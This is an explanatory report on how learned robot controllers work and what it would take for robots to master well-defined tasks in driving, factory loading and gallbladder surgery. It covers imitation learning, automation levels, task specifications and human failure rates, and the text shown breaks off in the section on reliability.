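# How soon robots could master well-defined tasks in driving, manufacturing and surgery

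## How does a learned robot controller work, and how does it differ from older robots?

A robot is a machine that senses itself or its surroundings and physically affects the world. Driverless cars, factory arms and the instruments that surgeons steer from a console are all robots. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes the main parts: sensors, which measure the surroundings and the robot's own posture; actuators, such as motors and grippers, which move it; and a control system, which turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators.

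A robot's control system strongly affects how soon it could drive, do factory work or carry out steps of a surgery with nobody standing by. Engineers used to write the system's rules by hand or leave the decisions to a human operator. Increasingly, they train it on recorded data instead.

### Programmed, teleoperated and learned robots

Most factory robots run on programmed automation, in which an engineer writes down the movements, or the rules that compute them, and the machine repeats them. Epoch AI, a research group that has surveyed what autonomous robots can do, gives the example of an arm made by FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. This works well as long as a fixture holds every frame in the same place. If a frame is a few centimetres off, the weld lands in the wrong spot unless the engineer foresaw the shift and wrote a rule for it.

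In teleoperation, a person makes the decisions. With the da Vinci surgical system, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controls, and the robot's instruments reproduce those movements inside the patient. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). That is good evidence that robotic instruments are mechanically fit for surgery, but not that a robot could operate alone, since the surgeon makes all the judgements. The Stanford review therefore classifies teleoperated surgical robots as robots without artificial intelligence.

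Engineers train a learned controller instead of writing down the robot's movements. The controller, called a policy, is a function (usually a neural network) that maps sensor measurements to the robot's next movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence, running on two-armed robots that fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. An engineer could hardly script the folding, because a shirt lies differently each time.

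In practice the methods overlap, because teleoperation supplies much of the data for learned control. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching a robot to grasp a surgical thread. An operator moved a "leader" arm by hand while a "follower" arm copied its joint positions, and a computer stored the camera images and joint positions ten times a second. Each stored situation, paired with the operator's response, is one training example.

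### One control cycle, step by step

A learned policy such as π0.7 runs in a loop. At the start of each cycle, π0.7 takes in up to four camera images (one from the front, one from each wrist and, on some robots, one from the rear) and the current positions of the joints. It also takes in a text instruction and up to six earlier frames from each camera, spaced one second apart, which give it a short record of what has already happened.

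The network uses these inputs to compute an "action chunk", a sequence of 50 commands that each set target positions for the joints or the gripper. Most of the robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new chunk computed from newer images.

The network chooses a target for each joint, and a proportional-derivative controller, which is classical engineering, drives the motors toward those targets. The controller pushes each joint harder the further the joint is from its target, and damps the motion so that the arm does not overshoot. A learned robot therefore still contains programmed parts, but its targets are chosen by a trained network.

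Computing a chunk takes time. In its simplest configuration, π0.7 needs 38 milliseconds on one data-centre processor, just under two control steps. With its memory of earlier frames and some other inputs switched on, it needs up to 127 milliseconds, or more than six steps. *FutureRTC* (2026), a paper on this delay, distinguishes two ways of handling it. One is synchronous execution, in which the robot stops and waits for each chunk. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, takes about 150 milliseconds per computation. A robot running at 20 hertz then stands still for three steps after every eight it executes, more than a quarter of the time.

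In asynchronous execution, the computer prepares the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one. The robot never stops, but the new chunk is based on images that are several steps old, and the movement can jerk where the two chunks meet. To address this, Physical Intelligence simulates delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, during training, so that the model learns to continue smoothly from the commands that the robot will have executed in the meantime.

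Slower computations run alongside the policy. A second model can guide the policy by generating pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. One set of pictures takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four processors, so the system refreshes them only when the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a similar split, in which one module interprets the scene three to five times a second and an action module runs at every control step.

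The same loop runs at different rates for different tasks. Yee and colleagues trained a policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. It takes in the endoscope image and the roll, tilt and insertion depth of two instruments, and outputs a chunk of 16 steps at 10 hertz. On live animals, the arms executed three actions from each chunk at 5 hertz, half the recorded speed, before moving to the next chunk. The surgeons who gave the demonstrations had moved their instruments at up to 110 millimetres a second, but the robot's controller allowed only 50.

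### Imitation learning and compounding error

The usual way to obtain a policy is imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. Write *o* for an observation (the images and joint positions), *a* for the action that the human demonstrator took at that moment, and π(*o*) for the action that the network proposes. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all recorded pairs, of

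‖π(*o*) − *a*‖²

which is the squared distance between the proposed movement and the demonstrated one. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, give this as the historically common choice. Mathematically it is ordinary curve fitting, with no notion of whether the task succeeded.

A low average error on the recorded pairs does not guarantee a working robot, because mistakes can compound. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visited. If mistakes did not affect later steps, a task of *T* steps would contain about *T*ε of them. But a wrong action moves the robot, and the next image may show a situation that appears in no demonstration. The policy is more likely to err there, which takes the robot even further from its training data.

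Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that the expected number of mistakes can grow as *T*²ε, where *T* is the number of steps and ε is the error rate per step. A 20-second task at 50 hertz has 1,000 steps. With an error rate of one in 10,000, *T*ε is 0.1 mistakes per attempt and *T*²ε is 100. The second number is a worst case, but some tasks reach it.

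*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives a harsher bound for continuous movements. It constructs a task with smooth physics in which the loss of performance doubles with each step. For robots whose commands are absolute positions, the paper notes that the loss grows more slowly, roughly as the square of the number of steps. Many of the arms discussed here take position targets, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to them.

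Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Dataset Aggregation, or DAgger. The current policy runs the robot, an expert gives the right action for each situation that comes up, and those answers join the training data for the next version. After enough rounds, the data cover the situations the policy brings about, including its mistakes. The guarantee then improves to about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a car drifts slightly in its lane, *u* is small. If recovery is impossible, as it may be after a cut through the wrong tissue, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

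### Why sequences of actions help

Action chunks save computation, but their larger benefit is reliability. Lazzati and colleagues trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks. Policies that predicted one action at a time succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, while those that predicted and executed chunks succeeded in 89.2%. On Tool Hang, a simulated task that demands high precision, the success rate was 28.0% with single actions and 75.2% with chunks.

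One cause is how people demonstrate tasks. To open a drawer, the human operators moved the gripper down to the handle, paused for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. The camera image hardly changes during the pause. A policy that outputs a single action from the current image cannot distinguish the start of the pause from the end, so at every step it has some chance of waiting and some chance of moving, and it may pull before the gripper has closed. A policy that outputs a chunk of several actions at once can include the whole pause in one chunk.

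Lazzati and colleagues tested the usual textbook explanation for why chunks help, which is that they leave fewer decisions at which errors can enter. They built policies that choose a new action at every step, but from an image several steps old. These delayed policies reached 94.0% on Libero-90, better than chunks, so fewer decisions cannot be the main reason. An older image helps because less error had accumulated when the camera took it, so it resembles the training data more closely.

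On Tool Hang the delayed policies scored only 51.6%, so something else contributes there. The paper's explanation is that training on chunks fits the relation between an action and many earlier observations at once, which has much the same effect as averaging several separately trained models. An earlier paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), proved that in systems that are stable by themselves, even short chunks can turn exponentially growing error into bounded error. The two accounts are compatible, since the proof gives conditions under which chunks must help and the experiments identify what helps on common tasks.

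While the robot works through a chunk of 25 commands, which takes half a second, new images have no effect on its movements. If an object slips during that time, the arm carries on as planned.

### Diffusion and flow models

Squared error seems flawed when demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the movement with the smallest average squared error goes through the middle and knocks the cup over. Diffusion and flow models avoid this by generating an action from random noise, so different noise can lead to different, equally valid movements.

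A flow model works as follows. Training takes a demonstrated action *a* and a random vector *z*, and mixes them into *I* = *ta* + (1 − *t*)*z*, where *t* is a random number between 0 and 1. The network *b* receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the observation, and training minimises the average of

‖*b*(*I*, *t*, *o*) − (*a* − *z*)‖²

The network learns which direction leads from the noise to the action. At run time, the computer starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the direction the network gives. π0.7 takes five steps to produce its chunk of 50 commands. Diffusion models, which are closely related, remove noise from an action in stages.

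These models now dominate robot learning, but the cup example may not explain why they work. Pan and colleagues compared flow models with squared-error policies on 28 standard benchmarks, using the same network architecture for both, which earlier comparisons had generally not done. The two performed about equally on most tasks, and flow models did clearly better only on tasks that required high precision, such as inserting one part into another. On the Tool Hang task, replacing each generated action with the average of 64 generated actions lowered success only from 80% to 76%. If the generated actions had been split between left and right, their average would have been useless. Pan and colleagues then built a much simpler policy that computes its answer in two stages, with some noise added during training, and it essentially matched the flow models. They conclude that the advantage comes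 from refining an answer in several supervised stages.

This settles the question for the standard benchmarks, whose demonstrations are fairly uniform, but it is less clear whether it holds for very large, mixed datasets. Ai and colleagues report that naive training on such a dataset does average different strategies together, with poor results. They therefore labeled each recorded episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that the network can distinguish good examples from bad ones.

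### What a vision-language-action model adds

A policy trained from scratch on one task can connect images to movements for little beyond that task. A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and adds the ability to output movements. π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, an openly available Google model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", takes the larger network's internal activity as input and produces the action chunk by flow matching. The larger network also trains on the movements, converted into discrete symbols. The action expert's training signal does not pass back into the larger network, which keeps the larger network's training more stable.

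Pretraining lets the robot act on words and objects that its demonstrations never paired. Ai and colleagues tested instructions such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup, which requires knowledge about spoons that comes from text and pictures. Pretraining also appears to reduce the need for demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained four policies on the same recordings of thread-grasping, and the largest pretrained model, π0, needed the fewest demonstrations to become competent. When trained on all the recordings, a smaller pretrained model did no better than a diffusion policy trained from scratch. The ranking is tentative because each model had only 20 test attempts.

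Not every developer builds on a vision-language model. According to Epoch AI, 1X derives actions from video-generation models, Skild AI pretrains in simulation across many robot bodies, and Generalist AI pretrains on large stores of real robot data. All of them expect broad pretraining to beat starting afresh on each task. Epoch AI also reports that the best performance on hard tasks still required further training on data from the task itself. π0.7 is a partial exception, since Ai and colleagues found that this one general model could match versions its developer had specialised for single tasks.

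### Practice after imitation

A policy trained by imitation will at best be about as good as the people who demonstrated the task. It also copies their pace, and people are often slow when they steer a robot remotely. Reinforcement learning is meant to overcome these limits by letting the robot attempt the task and scoring the outcome.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence does this. The score is deliberately crude. Each attempt loses one point per time step, and many more if it ends in failure. Physical Intelligence trains a separate network, the value function, on recorded attempts to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success. Comparing its estimates at two moments shows whether the actions in between helped.

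Suppose it estimates 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 200. The robot has gained 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so those actions have an "advantage" of +50. If a fumbled grasp had instead left the estimate at 320, the advantage would be −70.

Next, actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy then trains by imitation on all of them, including the failures. At run time the engineers always supply the positive label so that the policy produces the better behaviour. π0.7 extends this approach by having its operators request quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recorded range.

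The same loop also uses human corrections. During some attempts, an experienced operator watches and takes over when the robot is about to fail, and every such correction is labeled positive in the training data. This method descends from DAgger. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that taking over mid-task is disruptive and that operators correct inconsistently. They add that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler qualities such as overall speed, which the robot has to improve through its own practice. On the hardest tasks, the combined method roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour.

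The method works only if someone can tell whether an attempt succeeded and the robot can fail many times without serious harm or expense. Folding shirts meets both conditions. Driving in traffic and operating on living patients do not meet the second, which is a large part of why developers in those fields rely so much on simulation.

### How driving software differs

A driverless car also turns sensor readings into movements, but it controls only steering, throttle and brakes. The hard part is anticipating what other road users will do. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey, describes the classical solution as a chain of modules. Perception finds the vehicles, people and drivable surface around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a safe and comfortable path, and control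 converts it into commands. Detailed maps often make perception easier.

Engineers like this arrangement because they can test, repair or replace one module at a time. If the car brakes for a plastic bag, they can check whether the perception module misidentified the bag as a solid object or the planning module braked unnecessarily. The weakness is in the connections between modules. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a perception module may score well on detecting objects in ways that hardly matter for planning, and a prediction module may forecast futures the planner cannot use.

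In response, engineers use end-to-end training, in which they train the whole chain together and use errors in the final driving behaviour to adjust every part of it. In the purest form, a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take this approach. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Axios remarks that the company was also showing off.

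The publicity overstates the contrast, since Waymo's own software consists largely of learned networks. One network fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model handles unusual scenes that need more interpretation. The conference talk *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) showed both feeding another network, which outputs driving actions and predictions about other road users. According to Waymo (2026), the work is split because vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning on their own.

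Waymo's design is distinctive because it keeps explicit descriptions of objects in the middle of the system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), these allow separate software to check the car's plans while it drives. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* counters that Waymo has also published a research model, EMMA, that maps camera data directly to a planned path. The main disagreement is over how much of the system's inner workings an independent check must be able to read, which matters more for proving that a car is safe than whether the system is labeled "end-to-end".

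### Why contact is harder than free movement

Learned control is weakest at tasks that involve physical contact, which include most assembly work and nearly all surgery. Driving is easier in this respect because it largely requires avoiding contact with anything but the road.

When a robot arm moves through free space, a small position error does little harm. If the gripper is two millimetres off, the controller can correct it using the next camera image. Against a solid surface, the same error produces force. If the controller's target lies two millimetres inside a metal plate, the arm keeps pushing towards it, and a stiffer arm pushes harder. Contact also changes the physics abruptly. A loose part can suddenly jam, and a thread is either between the jaws or not. The gripper often blocks the camera's view of the spot where this happens.

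In a drawer experiment by Lazzati and colleagues, a single-step policy predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as a delayed one along most of the path. The single-step policy's error rose sharply around step 80, when the gripper had to grasp the handle and change direction.

Limited sensing is another handicap. Ai and colleagues list π0.7's inputs as images, joint positions and the prompt, with no direct measurement of force or touch. A person turning a key feels when it catches, but Epoch AI cites a roboticist who called turning a key extremely demanding for a robot without force sensing. Epoch AI also singles out flexible cables as notoriously difficult because they twist and sag as the robot moves them.

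Small errors in depth can make a learned surgical controller fail. Wang and colleagues tested four policies, and the most common failure of each was misjudging the distance to the thread, which happened in 20% to 35% of test attempts. More demonstrations did little to reduce these errors, so the limit is probably what two ordinary cameras can reveal about a thin thread. Yee and colleagues found that when the recorded demonstrations had a depth error of 2.7 millimetres, the policy completed the tissue-lifting stage in only 19% of trials. About half of that error came from a sensor that lagged about a third of a second behind the instrument. After they corrected the timing, the error fell to about 1.4 millimetres and the policy lifted the tissue in 81% of trials.

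## What makes a physical task well defined?

A physical task is well defined when people can write down four things in advance: the operating conditions, a goal that someone can check, a standard of quality and speed, and a safe response for when the conditions do not hold. A figure such as 81% success at lifting tissue depends on what counts as a lift, which tissue the robot handles and how much people help it. Without those details, nobody can compare two robots or judge whether either is ready for work.

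"Fold the laundry" is too vague to be a well-defined task. In a well-defined version, the robot might have to fold one dry cotton T-shirt, dropped on an empty table, into a rectangle of 25 by 35 centimetres within two minutes, and succeed in at least 99 of 100 attempts. If the shirt is torn, the robot would have to put it aside. The task is still hard, because the shirt can land in countless shapes and the definition doesn't specify how the robot should move, but anyone with a ruler and a clock can tell whether the robot has done it.

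Mastery means doing a well-defined task at least as reliably as a competent human, at a useful speed, with no person standing by to take over. *SRT-H* (2025) describes a learned controller of the same name that completed one stage of a gallbladder removal without human intervention in all eight attempts, each on an organ outside the body. Electronics360, a trade publication, reports that the results were comparable to a veteran surgeon's but that the robot took longer. This is good evidence that the controller can perform this stage, but it does not show mastery, because the robot was slower and eight attempts are too few to establish that it is as reliable as a surgeon.

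### Operating conditions and levels in driving

Driving engineers have precise terms for such definitions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the "operational design domain" as the conditions for which engineers designed a driving system. These can include weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. One of the standard's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. A system works as designed only when all of its conditions hold at once.

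ASAM, an industry standards body, argues in its OpenODD concept paper that engineers must define a driving system's operational design domain before they can establish what the system can and cannot do. SAE International notes that companies may also limit this domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue, so a narrow domain does not prove that the technology is weak.

The standard also covers what happens if the system fails or the car is about to leave its domain. Either the person or the software then has to perform the "fallback". For the software, this means reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless car in a city centre might turn on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for help.

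SAE International's six levels divide the driving between the person and the software. "Driving" here means steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

| SAE level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Nothing sustained, though it may give warnings or brake in an emergency | Drives |
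| 1: Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises and takes over immediately when necessary |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving within its domain | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
| 4: High driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback within its domain | Nothing while the system is on |
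| 5: Full driving automation | Does all the driving and the fallback wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive | Nothing while the system is on |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for mastery. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests help, but then it depends on the person to take over. At Level 4 the passenger can be asleep. Mastery does not require Level 5, because a Level 4 taxi can master driving within one city. Even a Level 5 car may stop in conditions that a human could not drive in, such as a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm.

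### What a level does not measure

An SAE driving automation level describes who is responsible for which part of the driving, not how well they do it. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, and SAE International considers it impossible to specify tests that would conclusively verify that level. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still officially responsible for being ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and intervenes. Two Level 4 cars could therefore have very different crash rates.

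A system with a higher level of driving automation is not necessarily harder to build. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, because physical barriers keep other traffic out. SAE International describes a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather as a significantly greater technical challenge. An accurate description of a system at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and the conditions it is designed to operate in.

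The public does not always read the levels this way. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found that people use the levels when they buy cars, and that manufacturers and policymakers use them to communicate. They also found that what the standard covers does not match what these groups understand and need to know. Still, they concluded that a clearly better system would be difficult to propose.

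Mastery requires Level 4 or 5, because every lower level depends on a person who can take over. It also requires a good enough safety record. Under the SAE standard, a remote assistant may look through the cameras of a stopped car and tell it that the object in its lane is only an empty bag. The car is still at Level 4 because it does all the driving itself. Mastery can reasonably allow the same kind of help if the car can wait safely until someone answers, but each call counts as an intervention and lowers the success rate.

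### Levels in surgery

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none. They proposed six.

| Surgical level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0: No autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements, as in teleoperation |
| 1: Robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control, and the robot gives mechanical guidance, for example by resisting movement into a forbidden area |
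| 2: Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches in a marked place, then monitors the robot and intervenes as needed |
| 3: Conditional autonomy | The system proposes strategies, the surgeon selects or approves one, and the robot carries it out without close oversight |
| 4: High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision |
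| 5: Full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed |

The SAE levels rise as the person does less of a single task, driving. The surgical levels rise both as the surgeon does less and as the robot makes larger decisions, so they do not correspond exactly to mastery of a task. A robot that clipped and cut a duct as reliably as a surgeon, with nobody watching, would be above Level 2, at which the surgeon monitors the work, but it would not need the medical judgement of Level 4.

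Different authors also place the same machines at different levels, so a claim that a surgical robot has reached Level 3 or 4 means little unless the scale is given. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at Level 0. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and De Momi, 2021) and the more recent review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* put most commercial systems there too. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a scale that starts at Level 1, and places the teleoperated da Vinci system there. It rates a robot that mills bone to a patient-specific plan at Level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts robotic bone milling at Level 4, because the machine cuts the tissue while the surgeon only supervises.

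Lee and colleagues add that levels cannot fully classify risk, which depends on the procedure. Their Level 3 group includes both the bone-milling robot and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants, where a mistake would usually do much less harm.

### Three tasks written as specifications

Factories define a task for each station, a place on the production line where one job happens. The specification covers the part, how it arrives, where it must end up and the cycle time, or time allowed per part. The table below describes one task from each sector in a similar form, with illustrative figures.

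| | Driving on mapped city streets | Loading a metal bracket into a fixture | Clipping and cutting in a gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Streets inside a stated boundary, at any hour, with no snow or ice and no speed limit above 45 mph | One type of bracket, flat to within 0.5 mm, loose in a bin under fixed lighting | A planned operation in which a surgeon has exposed the duct and artery, with no bleeding |
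| Goal | The passenger reaches the chosen address without a collision or traffic offence | The bracket rests on every locating pin and the clamp closes | Each tube has three clips and one cut, and nothing else is clipped or cut |
| Standard | No more crashes per mile than competent drivers have, and trips at most a quarter longer | 999 of 1,000 brackets loaded without help, at 20 seconds each | No more injuries or leaks than competent surgeons cause, within 20 minutes |
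| Safe response | Pull over, turn on the hazard lights and call for help | Put the bracket in a reject tray, or stop and signal a technician | Stop, release the tension on the tissue and call a surgeon |

Most of the driving specification is easy to state. The boundary can be drawn on a map, and anyone can check whether the passenger arrived. Road works are harder to specify, because an engineer can exclude them on paper but the car may not detect them until it has turned a corner. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle encounters unannounced construction inside its operating domain, cannot find a way around it and requests help from a remote person, who sends a new path.

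Some conditions also have no exact boundary. Another example in the standard is a Level 3 system that requires clearly visible lane lines. It can cross a short stretch of faded lines by using its map or following the car ahead, but it has to request help if the lines stay hidden for longer. The software must determine how long is too long. A car can usually stop, so it does not need a solution to every odd situation if it recognises trouble in time. Stopping can still be dangerous if the car has to do it in a lane of traffic.

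Success in the bracket task is even easier to check, because sensors at the pins can confirm contact. But contact is only a proxy for the real goal, which is a good weld. A badly bent bracket will not fit, so the sensors detect the problem and the robot rejects it. A slightly bent one may touch every pin, pass the check and cause a bad weld at the next station. Engineers can add a camera that measures each bracket before loading, but they cannot list everything that might go wrong. For example, two brackets may arrive stuck together with oil, or someone may tip the wrong parts into the bin.

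A rule to reject anything unfamiliar works only if the robot can tell when something is unfamiliar. In the World Economic Forum's *The hardest advances in robotics are behind us* (2026), Shao Tianlan, who heads the robotics company Mech-Mind, warns that robots struggle to detect abnormalities. The panellists in the article agreed that robots handle repetition well but still struggle to improvise when a process breaks down.

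In the surgical task, the robot seals and cuts the two tubes attached to the gallbladder: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this stage into 17 smaller tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. For each tube, it then places three clips and makes one cut, returning to a home position after each action. The 17 tasks don't include reloading the clip applier or exchanging it for scissors, which happen between tasks.

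Surgeons already have a checkable condition for starting this stage, the "critical view of safety". *Advances in the management of acute cholecystitis* lists three criteria for it: the surgeon must have cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the area around the duct and artery, separated the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirmed that no more than two structures enter the gallbladder. An American surgical society's safety programme also calls for a pause before clipping or cutting, which would be a natural moment to hand over to a robot.

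Scarred or inflamed anatomy is much harder to specify. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, warn that surgeons cannot always achieve this view. Screening patients beforehand helps only partly. *Advances in the management of acute cholecystitis* lists warning signs such as symptoms for more than 72 hours or a white-cell count above 18,000 per cubic millimetre, but notes that an operation can be difficult without any of them. *Subtotal cholecystectomy for difficult acute cholecystitis* defines a difficult case by events such as an operation longer than 180 minutes or blood loss above 300 millilitres. A hospital can measure both, but only after the operation has begun, so neither can be a condition for starting it.

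The safe response is the least well-defined part of the surgical specification. The *2020 WSES guidelines for the detection and management of bile duct injury* advise surgeons to recognise danger, stop dissecting and change to a "bailout" procedure. *Navigating the Impossible Gallbladder* describes several, including removing only part of the gallbladder, converting to open surgery, draining the gallbladder and abandoning the operation. The choice depends on what the surgeon finds, the surgeon's experience and the patient's other illnesses.

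When something goes wrong, a car mostly needs to stop safely, but a surgical robot that stops leaves a patient in the middle of an operation, possibly bleeding, and a surgeon has to finish. If the surgeon must arrive within seconds, one has to stand by, and the robot has not mastered the task. To operate without a surgeon standing by, the robot would have to keep the patient stable until one arrived, a further skill it would not learn from clipping and cutting.

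### Would programmed automation be enough?

One objection is that a task defined this tightly does not need learned control. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a review of where the field is heading, says that hand-engineered control is effective for well-defined tasks in predictable environments, such as assembling vehicles, but struggles with open-ended problems.

Many well-defined tasks do not need learned control, including those done by airport shuttles and welding arms. Bone milling is also well defined, and Gumbs and colleagues point out that its autonomy is programmed, not learned. Bone is rigid, so a plan made before the operation still fits once the robot has located the bone, whereas soft tissue changes shape when an instrument pulls on it.

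But a task can be well defined even when some details are unpredictable, as with the dropped T-shirt or brackets lying in a heap. Learned control is useful when people can state and check the goal but cannot write adequate rules for reaching it. If a feeder delivered each bracket in the same position, a programmed arm would probably be better, because it is easier to inspect and needs no training data.

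A single task can also use both approaches. GESDA expects hybrids of learned and engineered control to spread, partly because real-world robot data are scarce. At the bracket station, a learned policy could pick a part out of the heap and a programmed movement could press it onto the pins. A well-defined task therefore does not always need a learned robot, and forecasts for learned control should exclude work that programmed machines already do well.

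### When is a definition too narrow?

Conversely, a developer could keep narrowing the definition until the robot passes. The surgical work shows how much a definition can leave out. Hansen and colleagues, whose recordings trained SRT-H, used pig organs that people had first dissected until the critical view was clear. A third robotic arm held each organ almost vertical throughout, a custom rack supported it from below, and a clamp kept bile from leaking out of the duct. The researchers also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.

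All of this is legitimate in research, and Hansen and colleagues state it openly. Engineers also rely heavily on narrow conditions to make machines safe. Shao told the World Economic Forum's audience that safe deployment depends on well-defined boundaries and clear rules. But a success rate measured under such conditions applies only to cases that meet them, and not all human patients will. *Subtotal cholecystectomy for difficult acute cholecystitis* reports that surgeons can complete keyhole gallbladder removal in 90% of planned operations and 70% of emergencies, so even a perfect robot confined to keyhole surgery could not complete the operation for many emergency patients.

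A fair rule has two parts. Developers should fix the definition before the test, in terms that let someone recognise a qualifying case before the robot starts. They should then count the human work that remains, including any work needed to create the right conditions. If a person needs *h* seconds to do a job by hand, the average time saved per job is

*h* − *p* − (1 − *cs*)*r*

where *p* is the human time spent preparing each job, *c* is the share of jobs that meet the conditions, *s* is the success rate on those jobs, and *r* is the human time needed for each job the robot does not complete.

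Suppose loading a bracket by hand takes 12 seconds, preparing it for the robot takes 2, and each job the robot doesn't complete takes a technician 60. If 95% of brackets meet the conditions and the robot succeeds with 98% of those, the factory saves about 6 seconds of labour per bracket, half the original amount. If only 85% meet the conditions, the factory saves no labour, even though the robot still succeeds with 98% of the brackets that do.

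By this measure, automating only the clipping and cutting would save little, even if the robot succeeded every time, because a surgeon would still have to expose the duct and artery beforehand and remove the gallbladder from the liver afterwards. The task could be worth automating if the robot injured fewer patients than surgeons do, but to show that, researchers would have to compare injury rates in people rather than measure success rates on prepared organs.

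## How reliable must a robot be, and how much testing proves it?

Competent drivers and surgeons rarely fail badly, so the standard for mastery is high. Because rare failures take many attempts to observe, a robot may meet the standard long before anyone can prove it.

### How often people fail

The best driving figures come from NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency. Its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) counts crashes and injuries, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects deaths. For gallbladder removal, *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) summarises national databases and earlier reviews. It focuses mainly on bile duct injury, the most serious complication of the keyhole operation.

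| Failure | Rate with people in control |
|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, US, 2024 | 1.9 per million miles |
| Person injured in a crash, US, 2024 | 0.74 per million miles |
| Person killed in a crash, US, 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million miles |
| Bile duct injury of any kind | 4 per 1,000 planned removals, 8 per 1,000 emergency removals |
| Major bile duct injury | 1 per 1,000 planned removals, 3 per 1,000 emergency removals |

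The crash figure is too low as a standard for robots, for two reasons. First, people do not report every crash to the police. The non-profit National Safety Council (NSC) estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes in 2024, against 6.18 million in the police reports, which would raise the rate to about 4 per million miles. Second, the figure counts a collision once, however many vehicles are involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo points out that a robot fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the comparable human figure must count vehicles too. The national rate is about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

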